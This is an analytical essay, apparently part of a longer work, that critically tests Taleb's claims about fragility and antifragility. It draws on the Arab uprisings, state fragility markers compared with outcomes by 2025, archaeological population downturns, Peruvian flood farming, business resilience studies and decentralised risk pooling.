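Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth made the fullest case for this in "The Black Swan of Cairo", a 2011 article in *Foreign Affairs* about the Arab uprisings. According to the notes in Farnam Street's *Suppressing Volatility*, they argued that a complex system kept artificially calm becomes extremely fragile while showing no visible risk. Commentators had first blamed rising commodity prices for the riots in Tunisia and Egypt, which Taleb and Blyth compared to blaming the last grain of sand for the collapse of a sand pile. They wanted analysts to study the system instead of trying to predict which event would bring it down. They also held that the longer a blowup takes to arrive, the more harm it does.

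This depends on whether stopping a disturbance leaves behind anything that could make a later one worse. When rangers put out a small forest fire, the dead wood stays on the ground and can feed a bigger fire later, whereas putting out a small kitchen fire doesn't make the next one bigger.

Political resentment could keep building up under suppression, or it could fade over time. Suppose a regime creates one unit of resentment a year, and the harm from a revolt equals the square of the accumulated total. If resentment never fades, a revolt does 100 units of harm after 10 years and 1,600 after 40. If a fifth of it fades each year, the total never exceeds 5, so a revolt does about 20 units of harm after 10 years and 25 after 40, and long suppression is hardly more dangerous than short suppression. Nobody has measured how fast resentment fades.

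The Arab uprisings of 2011 don't settle whether suppressing dissent makes states fragile. The rulers of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen fell, but every Arab monarchy survived, including some that tolerated very little dissent. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending and sent troops to help Bahrain's rulers. Which rulers survived probably depended more on money and outside protection than on how much they suppressed dissent.

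Egypt's rulers had also suppressed more than volatility. In *Is the Arab Spring a Black Swan?* (2011), the international lawyer Richard Falk described a widespread view in Cairo that a government closer to public opinion would change Egypt's policy on Israel and the Palestinians. The regime had ignored this settled opinion, and letting opinion fluctuate would not have addressed it.

Egypt's army removed an elected president in 2013 and suppressed dissent again. Taleb and Blyth's argument implies that this suppression will lead to a later and possibly worse upheaval, but they give no date, so years of calm can't refute it.

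### Five markers of a fragile state

In "The Calm Before the Storm" (2015), Taleb and the intelligence specialist Gregory Treverton proposed five markers meant to identify fragile states without predicting which shocks will hit them.

- **Centralised decisions.** One bad decision affects the whole country, and plotters have only one centre to seize. They think this helped the colonels who took over Greece in 1967, while Italy's scattered centres of power protected it.
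- **An economy with few sources of income.** A 30-dollar fall in the oil price harms Saudi Arabia much more than twice as much as a 15-dollar fall.
- **Debt.** As revenue falls short, losses accelerate.
- **Little political change.** Regular changes of government relieve pressure and remove cronies, provided the swings are moderate.
- **No recent record of surviving a large shock.** "Recent" means within about two decades.

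They add that a state with two markers is more than twice as fragile as a state with one, though they present no data for this.

The last marker combines two ideas. Surviving a shock may only *reveal* that a state was already strong, or it may *make* the state stronger, for example by teaching officials what to change. Taleb and Treverton accept both. They say that Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand showed robustness by surviving the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, and that their later success suggests they might even be antifragile. But countries that were already strong would have done well afterwards even if the crisis had not strengthened them, and Taleb and Treverton do not test whether these countries handled a later shock better.

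### Ten years later

Taleb and Treverton's main comparison was between Syria and Lebanon. Syria had looked stable until its civil war, which had killed more than 100,000 people by 2013. Lebanon had long been turbulent, but it withstood the war next door, and in 2013 its rate of violent death was lower than that of Washington, D.C. They credited Lebanon's small size, open economy and decentralised politics, and the lessons of its own civil war.

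Taleb had already written in *The Black Swan* (2007) that calm dictatorships such as Syria and Saudi Arabia faced a larger risk of chaos than Italy. He was right about Syria. The table compares other judgments from the 2015 article with what had happened by January 2025.

| Country | Judgment in 2015 | By January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | Robust so far | Its banks collapsed in 2019, the state defaulted in 2020, and it suffered a destructive war in 2024 |
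| Saudi Arabia | Fragile, "an easy call" | The monarchy had survived a long slump in oil prices |
| Bahrain | Extremely fragile | The monarchy was still in power |
| Egypt | Fragile | The military-backed government was still in power, despite currency crises |
| Venezuela | Fragile | The economy had shrunk by about three-quarters and over 7 million people had left, but the government remained |
| Italy | No signs of fragility | Governments kept changing, without a breakdown |

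Venezuela is their clearest success and Lebanon their clearest failure, even though one of their own markers pointed to fragility in Lebanon. They call debt perhaps the most critical source of fragility, and Lebanon's public debt was among the largest in the world relative to its economy. They also marked France down for its debt but found no signs of fragility in Italy, which owed considerably more for its size.

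Syria doesn't fit the markers very well either. It was highly centralised and had almost no political change, but no sector supplied much more than a quarter of its output, and its foreign debt was low. The regime had also survived an uprising in 1982 and the death of its leader in 2000. Because there are five markers with no fixed weights, an analyst can explain almost any outcome afterwards by stressing the ones that fit.

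By 2017 Taleb was calling Saudi Arabia the most fragile nation on earth because no change of power had ever tested its institutions, according to *Saudi Arabia crackdown and persistence of the unforeseen* (Authers, 2017). The kingdom may be fragile, and a fragile state can last for years if nothing disturbs it. But the warning has no date, and if neither collapse nor survival would count against it, events can't test it.

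Taleb and Treverton say that the markers are only warning signals and can't show with high confidence that a country is stable. Even warning signals need to be compared with a simpler method. Suppose 5 countries in 100 break down within ten years, and a method labels 40 countries fragile. If those 40 include 4 of the 5 that break down, the other 36 warnings were false. A list of the 40 poorest countries might do just as well, since civil wars are more common in poor countries.

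### Switzerland and the city-states

A simple example illustrates Taleb and Treverton's argument for decentralisation. Suppose a country has ten provinces, any new policy has a 10 percent chance of failing, and a failed policy costs each province that adopts it 1 billion dollars. If each province chooses its own policy, the country loses 1 billion on average. If a ministry chooses one policy for all ten, the average loss is the same, but the country has a 10 percent chance of losing 10 billion.

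So decentralisation makes disasters smaller but doesn't by itself reduce the average loss. It could do so if losses grow faster than the number of provinces that fail. If ten provinces failing together cost 30 billion because none could help the others, the ministry's policy, with a 10 percent chance of failing, would cost 3 billion on average. Decentralisation could also reduce the average loss if provinces copy whatever worked next door. A ministry with better experts, however, might choose a policy with only a 2 percent chance of failing.

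Switzerland, which Taleb and Treverton describe as effectively made up of village-states, fits the argument, but it is also rich, mountainous and neutral, and both world wars largely spared it. The Swiss cantons also fought a civil war in 1847, when they were only loosely joined, and their long internal peace began after they adopted a stronger federal government in 1848. At most, the Swiss case supports combining local power with central authority.

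The evidence from city-states has a survivorship problem. Taleb and Treverton say that Venice, Dubai, Geneva and Singapore owe their success to their smallness, but in the same article they list Alexandria, Smyrna, Thessaloniki and Aleppo as trading cities that larger states absorbed. Smallness may also have left those four unable to defend themselves.

They also argue that the Ming dynasty and ancient Egypt centralised after they had thrived, so centralisation can't have caused their success and probably caused their decline. The timing supports the first conclusion, but the second is weaker because rulers may centralise when an empire is already in trouble.

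### Past populations after repeated downturns

Testing whether repeated shocks make societies stronger requires evidence from more than a few countries over more than a decade, which archaeology can provide. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) combined evidence covering 30,000 years from 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics.

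They used radiocarbon dates as a rough index of population, since more dated remains from a period suggest more human activity. They then fitted a steady-growth curve to each region's index and looked for *downturns*, when the index fell clearly below the curve. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years.

Let b be the index at the start of a downturn, x its lowest value and e its value at the end. Riris and colleagues calculated two scores:

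resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1.

If the index falls from 100 to 60 and ends at 90, resistance is 1 − 80/140, or about 0.43, and resilience is 80/50 − 1, or 0.6. A resilience of 1 means a full return to the starting level.

Both scores were higher where downturns were more frequent. Riris and colleagues estimate that frequency accounted for 46 percent of the variation in resistance and 29 percent in resilience. Farmers and herders had more downturns than most other groups. The researchers speculate that survivors learned more about their land and passed on the practices that had worked.

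The definition of frequency weakens this result. Each downturn's frequency is its number in the region's sequence divided by its length. The fifth downturn in a region therefore has a frequency of 50 per thousand years if it lasted a century, but only 10 if it lasted five centuries. Shorter downturns get higher frequencies and also have less time to become deep, so some of the link between frequency and resistance could come from the formula rather than from anything people learned.

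Riris and colleagues also count downturns rather than shocks. A population that came through ten droughts without shrinking would appear to have had no disturbances, and the study left out regions with no reported downturns. In 65 of the 154 cases, the cause was unclear. Carleton and Groucutt, in *Sum things are not what they seem*, warn more generally about statistical analyses of pooled radiocarbon dates. Riris and colleagues' method allows for errors in dating and sampling, but it can't correct for measuring the frequency of disturbances by counting downturns.

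If the result holds, it shows growing resilience, which is a form of strengthening. It doesn't show that downturns left populations better off, since in 133 of the 154 cases the index was still below its starting level when the downturn ended.

The resilience score couldn't have shown such a gain anyway. In the example above, ending at 110 gives the same score as ending at 90, and ending at 150 gives −0.11, which is lower than the score for no recovery. Eleven downturns in central China, Korea and the Caribbean had negative scores because activity ended higher than it began. These downturns came closest to a gain, but even in them the index stayed below the growth curve.

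### Farming with floods in Peru

Peru's north coast is a better candidate for a society that gained from shocks, because its farmers used the floods. The coast normally gets 12 to 40 millimetres of rain a year. Every six to ten years, the warm Pacific currents known as El Niño bring heavy rain, up to 170 times the usual amount in a strong event, and floods carry silt and boulders down the ravines.

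*El Niño resilience farming on the north coast of Peru* (Caramanica, Mesia and colleagues, 2020) reports that farmers on the Pampa de Mocan, a desert plain, built irrigation systems that took in floodwater and used it to grow crops, a practice with a 2,000-year history. Such a field could gain from variation in rainfall. Suppose a crop needs 100 millimetres of water. Ten years with 30 millimetres each produce no harvest, but nine years with none and one with 300 produce a harvest from the same total rainfall. Nobody has harvest records to confirm that the real fields worked this way, and Caramanica and colleagues called the practice resilience.

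Jaffe, Caramanica and Price (2023), in *Towards an antifragility framework in past human–environment dynamics*, make the stronger claim that the nearby *check-dams* improve with each flood. These dams are long piles of stones that slow a flood without stopping it. Fine silt fills the gaps between the stones, the silt holds water, and plants take root and slow the next flood.

Researchers studied two dams, one of them 1.47 kilometres long and over 9 metres high. Satellite and drone images show some scrub before a flood in 2017, fresh silt and new growth just after it, and far more plant cover after another flood in 2023. Fields below the larger dam have survived since before the Spanish conquest.

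This is evidence that the dams still work, but not that they work better after each flood. Plants spread in a desert after any heavy rain, and the 2023 flood may have left more water. Silt also takes up space that the next flood's debris could have filled, which could make a dam less effective. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that showing an improvement would require measuring the flow in several floods, and that nobody has done this, so it is plausible but untested that floods strengthen the dams.

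Shocks could also improve one part of a society without benefiting the whole. For example, a dam could improve while the state around it collapsed. *1000 years of population, warfare, and climate change in pre-Columbian societies* found that drought and flood were key factors in both the growth and the demise of the Moche, who ruled on the same coast some centuries before the conquest.

Jaffe and colleagues also describe a society that may have weakened for lack of stress. The Liangzhu people of eastern China built large dams and canals about 5,000 years ago, during a period of alternating wet and dry spells. The climate then became drier. They built few new dams after about 2700 BC and did hardly any maintenance after about 2450 BC. When heavy rain returned around 2300 BC, their centre fell, although the region had been just as wet before.

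Of these cases, this one comes closest to Taleb's argument about calm. But nobody suppressed the floods, and neglect alone could explain the failure. If so, regular inspections would have protected the Liangzhu as well as regular floods did, with less damage.

### Companies before and after a crisis

Companies keep accounts, which should make it easier for researchers to tell whether a company recovered from a shock or gained from it. In *Resilience, robustness, and antifragility*, Munoz, Billsberry and Ambrosini object that a major review of organisational resilience overemphasised stability, and they contrast resilience with robustness and antifragility.

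Different kinds of adversity call for different responses. A hospital facing a power cut needs robustness, because even a short failure could kill someone. A hotel that closes after a flood mainly needs to reopen. A shop whose customers start buying online might gain by changing what it does, since returning to its old form would help little.

Munoz, Todres and Rook, in *Empowering organisations to gain from uncertainty*, classify antifragile routines by timing (before or after the disruption) and by type (redundancy or flexibility). For redundancy, a bakery could buy a second oven in advance or rent one after the first breaks. For flexibility, it could train its staff in several jobs in advance or switch to home deliveries once its restaurant customers close. The classification helps a manager list the options, but they may not produce a gain. A second oven, for example, usually only allows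 the bakery to keep producing bread.

The three pandemic success stories discussed earlier can't fill this gap, because Munoz and colleagues knew the outcomes when they chose the cases and relied mainly on media reports. Zoom already sold video calls when the pandemic increased demand for them, so the 418 percent growth in its adoption rate in the first two months of 2020 looks more like luck than antifragility. Disney gained streaming subscribers, but its streaming service made an operating loss of 420 million dollars in 2023, so the size of its gain depends on whether we count subscribers or profit.

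A better study would choose firms before the outcome was known and compare those with flexible routines to similar firms without them, which Munoz and colleagues did not do. Suppose 50 retailers with flexible routines earned 8 percent more after a crisis than before it, while 50 similar retailers without them earned 7 percent more. The routines would then account for about 1 percentage point of the gain, and whatever helped all 100 retailers would account for the rest.

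### Rules that change and reserves that absorb losses

States can also grow stronger by changing their rules after a crisis. In 2015, an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea infected 186 people and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. When Covid-19 arrived in January 2020, the government approved a test within about two weeks. The virus was different but the problem was similar, so this comes fairly close to seeing how the same state handles the same shock twice.

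Temporary rules can work like options. In 2020 England introduced a fast and cheap licence for restaurants to put tables on the pavement. The scheme had an expiry date, so Parliament could have let it lapse, but it extended the scheme several times and made it permanent in 2024. A government can also use this flexibility to keep emergency powers that it should have given up.

South Korea's improvement came from its national government, which fits poorly with the view that centralisation makes states fragile. Taleb and Treverton make an exception only for the military, but epidemics also cross town boundaries, and a town can't easily develop its own test for the disease.

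Central support may also allow local experiments to fail safely, as Taleb and Treverton's own examples suggest. They write that the most resilient polities of the past were city-states under empires that gave them some protection, and that Abu Dhabi had to rescue Dubai after the 2008 financial crisis. Dubai could take large risks partly because a richer neighbour could cover its losses.

Suppose ten towns each have 20 million dollars in reserve, and each tries a project with an 80 percent chance of gaining 10 million and a 20 percent chance of losing 30 million. Each project gains 2 million dollars on average. But a failure bankrupts the town, and there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of the ten will fail. If the towns pool their reserves and results, the pool runs out only if eight or more projects fail, and the chance of that is about 1 in 13,000 if the failures are independent.

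Insurance of this kind differs from suppression because projects still fail and everyone can see which ones. Unemployment benefits and the safety net that Taleb wants for entrepreneurs work the same way. They are a form of redundancy, which Taleb recommended along with avoiding debt in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton.

A shared fund has its own weaknesses. A recession could make all ten projects fail together, and towns that expect a rescue may take worse risks, as bankers did before 2008. If the fund fails, every town loses its protection at once. These are good reasons to limit what the centre guarantees, but not to leave each town on its own. Taleb and Treverton's first marker should therefore distinguish a government that makes every town's decisions from one that insures towns against their own mistakes.
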